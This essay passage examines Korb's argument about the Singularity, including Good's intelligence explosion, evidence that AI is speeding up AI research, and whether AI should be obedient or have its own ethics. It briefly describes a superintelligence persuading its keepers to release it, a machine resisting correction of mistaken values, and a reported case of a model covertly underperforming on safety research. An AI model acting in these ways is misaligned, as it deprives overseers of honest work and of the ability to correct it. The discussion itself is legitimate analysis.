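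Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a machine would pass the bet's test in time. In October 2025, they put the chance at 85%. If they are right, the winning machine will probably be a language model. Kurzweil would then have been right about the date but wrong to expect that passing the test would depend on reverse-engineering the brain.

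## Runaway improvement and the ethics of building AI

### Good's argument

Korb's claim that a genuine pass would launch the Singularity rests on an argument that Irving John Good published in 1965. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. His argument has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
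2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

Korb quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits the rest of the sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The omission matters because Korb ends his article by asking whether people should make AI docile at all.

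The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out more carefully and finds its most doubtful assumption in the fourth step. He calls this assumption a proportionality thesis: any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never gets much beyond 21%, and there is no explosion.

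Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible, partly because only a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who invented the computer, from an average person, who invents nothing important. Turing also built on other people's mathematics and engineering, which weakens the example. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, and only evidence can settle whether returns diminish.

### From conversation to AI research

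I. J. Good started from a machine that was better than anyone at everything. Korb starts from a much weaker assumption, a machine that passes the Turing Test. By his own summary of the test, such a machine is at least as intelligent as a normal human, but a normal human has no idea how to improve an AI. His argument therefore also needs the unstated premise that a machine that can converse like a person can do AI research about as well as the people who built it.

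This premise has some support. In a long test, a sceptical questioner could ask for a better learning algorithm. A machine with a person's ability to learn could also study the subject for years, and its owner could run thousands of copies. But a candidate could say it knows nothing about algorithms without revealing that it is a machine, because most people would say the same. The test measures whether a machine seems human, so a machine can pass without showing any skill at designing better machines, which is the skill Good's argument requires.

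Korb bases his timescale for AI on emulating a human brain. This adds a difficulty because, as Chalmers points out, emulation isn't obviously a method that people can extend to reach greater intelligence. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more accurate copy. Emulated researchers might work faster on faster hardware, but they would still need some other method to make anything more intelligent than themselves.

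Chalmers also shows that the loop could start without a human-like machine. It needs an ability that helps to produce more of itself. His example is programming, since a program that was good enough at writing its successor could set off an intelligence explosion.

This is closer to what has happened since. Language models passed five-minute Turing tests in 2025 without setting off runaway improvement. The signs of AI improving AI come instead from models that write code and run experiments.

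### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for its conclusion about the cause.

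If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so that improvement takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

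Cotra acknowledges that the tenfold figure depends heavily on the model. Another check gives a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, but a doubling would still be a large change in the process that Korb described in 2014 as "comparatively painfully slow".

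A faster pace of progress becomes an explosion only if the pace keeps rising. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour. That labour has to increase the total research effort, which also depends on computing power, and the extra effort has to produce more capable models. The growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up while its progress doubled, so extra labour evidently helps to some degree without extra compute. But a shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely but is still "far from inevitable".

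The doubling may have another cause. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which get extra training to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's came in late 2025, so it may be the same improvement arriving later. This is a good objection to inferring the cause from the public trend, but it can't settle the question, because METR also saw internal evidence that wasn't public.

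OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

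This is weaker evidence for Good's loop than the Anthropic assessment. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the change came from OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. Broader measures of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that models are improving seven times as fast at research,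 or that AI caused the change.

AI is very probably speeding up AI research, and the loop that Korb took from Good has at least begun to operate. Nobody has shown that it will sustain itself. The companies are concerned enough to discuss limits. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures partly to help developers agree on shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal, under which each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements and wouldn't cross one until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss for this but shares the aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

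### Why start on the ethics early?

Korb was sceptical of any near-term Singularity but wanted people to start working on its ethics straight away. He credited the argument to Chalmers, who was less sceptical. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Like Korb, he thought software was the main obstacle and distrusted forecasts that simply extended hardware trends.

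Korb's case for acting early doesn't depend on when an intelligence explosion might happen. An explosion could lead to cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or to human extinction, so even a small chance of one justifies some thought about how to improve the outcome. It also makes sense to start before the machines exist, because the values of the first systems may shape the systems they design, and an early mistake could be very hard to undo.

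Korb's doubts about his own forecast justify starting work early, even though that work may be wasted. If AI were 500 years away, people today would know almost nothing about the machines they were preparing for, and their descendants would have plenty of time. But Korb admitted that nobody had mastered predicting software, and a person who might be wrong by centuries has good reason to prepare for an early arrival. His advice was sensible even for people who accepted his date, and developments since have made it look better.

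Six months after Korb's article, his Monash colleague David Dowe, a computer scientist, expressed a similar view in The Conversation. He was responding to Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Dowe shared the concern and traced it to Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer who wrote in 1967 that the dangers were serious and that many people should think about them before they arose. Solomonoff expected AI to arrive suddenly, with people going from no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in a month or so. That hasn't happened so far, as developers have had years of experience with increasingly capable systems.

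Dowe worried about ordinary computer faults as well as machines that surpass people. People were already handing responsibility to computers in air traffic control, guided missiles and driverless trucks, where such faults could do great damage. In one of his scenarios, a computer transcribes speech badly, a poor automatic translation makes it worse, and the result corrupts a machine's instructions. Some systems might also be so fast, with such small components, that people would struggle to turn them off. Korb's remedy of building in a real ethics wouldn't help much here. A machine with excellent values can still do harm if it receives the wrong instruction, so people would still need a way to stop it.

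### Obedience or a genuine ethics

Korb presents two ways to make AI safe. One is to bind it to do what people want, which he associates with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under Asimov's three laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Korb says Asimov "(implicitly)" advocated enslaving AIs. This is a little unfair, since many of Asimov's stories are about the laws going wrong. The laws also don't require simple obedience, because a robot has to refuse an order to hurt someone. But they do put the robot's own interests last, which is what Korb objects to.

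Korb doubts that enslaving intelligences far greater than our own has much merit, "ethically or practically". He gives no reasons for either objection, and the ethical one needs different reasons from the practical one.

The ethical objection is that enslaving an AI would wrong it. This can only be true if the AI has interests that matter morally, perhaps because it is conscious. Intelligence alone isn't enough. It is odd that Korb stresses how far the machines would exceed us, since enslaving a genius is no worse than enslaving anyone else. Someone who agrees with Searle that running a program never amounts to understanding could say there is nobody to enslave. Chalmers, who takes machine consciousness seriously, writes that if developers tested conscious AIs in a simulated world and then switched it off, this would be "a form of genocide". A designer might try to avoid the objection by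 making a machine that wants to serve. Some people would find that acceptable, while others would find it worse because the designer has arranged for the victim not to mind.

The practical objection is that the restraints wouldn't hold. Chalmers argues this about machines confined to a virtual world. Such machines are useless unless people can at least observe them, and a superintelligence that could communicate with its keepers could work out how to persuade them to release it. For instance, it could promise to cure diseases and point to the people who would die in the meantime. Confinement might still work for a while with early, weaker systems.

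This argument is strong against locks but weaker against obedience that the machine itself values. A machine that values following instructions has no motive to escape. Chalmers suggests giving AIs what he calls "Asimovian maxims", which are to value human survival and well-being and obeying human commands. He would then add other human values, such as peace, justice and scientific progress. So the same machine can value both obedience and ethics, and Korb's choice is less stark than he makes it sound.

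Korb doesn't define "a genuine ethics" in the article. In context, it must mean that an AI would act well because of its own values, without being ordered to. He had written about the idea in 2007 and was still writing on the subject in *On Possible and Impossible AI Ethics*, a note for a 2022 issue of The Reasoner. A more concrete hint is that Korb and his co-authors simulated utilitarian agents in *Evolving Ethics*. A utilitarian judges an action by its effect on overall well-being.

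If that is the ethics he had in mind, it isn't obviously safe for people. Chalmers warns that human survival is "at best unclear" if a superintelligence values humans only as one case of conscious or intelligent life. An impartial utilitarian machine might conclude that the resources people use could support many more, or much happier, minds of another kind. The machine would arguably be right, but that would reassure hardly anyone who wants to prevent "Hollywood's fantasies."

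Chalmers considers a view, drawn from Immanuel Kant, that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, so an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". He leans towards David Hume's view that a being can value anything at all, however rational it is. Korb's proposal to build ethics into AI makes more sense on Hume's view, because if intelligence brought morality with it, nobody would have to build it in.

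### Keeping a machine correctable

The best reply to Korb is that nobody knows how to check whether the ethics they have built into an AI is right. Developers train models by rewarding certain behaviour, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly later. A machine sincerely committed to a mistaken ethics would also have a reason to resist correction, since by its own standards the correction would make the world worse.

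The machine should therefore let people stop and change it even when it is sure that it is right. If its values are good, people lose the good it would have done while they were wrongly interfering. Bad values are far more serious in Good's loop because the machine can pass them on to its successors, and letting people intervene gives them a chance to catch the mistake before that happens.

Microsoft has taken this approach in a draft code of conduct for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well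 it works.

Anthropic has come closer to what Korb wanted. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The company says it wants Claude to have good values and use judgement, and it mostly prefers explaining its reasons to laying down rules. For now, though, it asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values, because flawed training could have given Claude mistaken values without its knowing. Claude may still refuse a request it considers wrong and say why.

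This combination avoids much of what is wrong with Asimov's second law, which makes a machine only as good as the person giving it orders. A machine that only has to accept correction can refuse a criminal's orders and still let its developers switch it off, but it mustn't resist in secret. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

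Korb's objections still apply. If an AI has interests, requiring it to accept shutdown could wrong it, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has moral status. The practical objection takes a new form, because a machine far more intelligent than its developers could probably get around any correction it wanted to avoid. Correction would then work only if the machine were willing to allow it, and developers would have to build in that willingness as reliably as the rest of its ethics.
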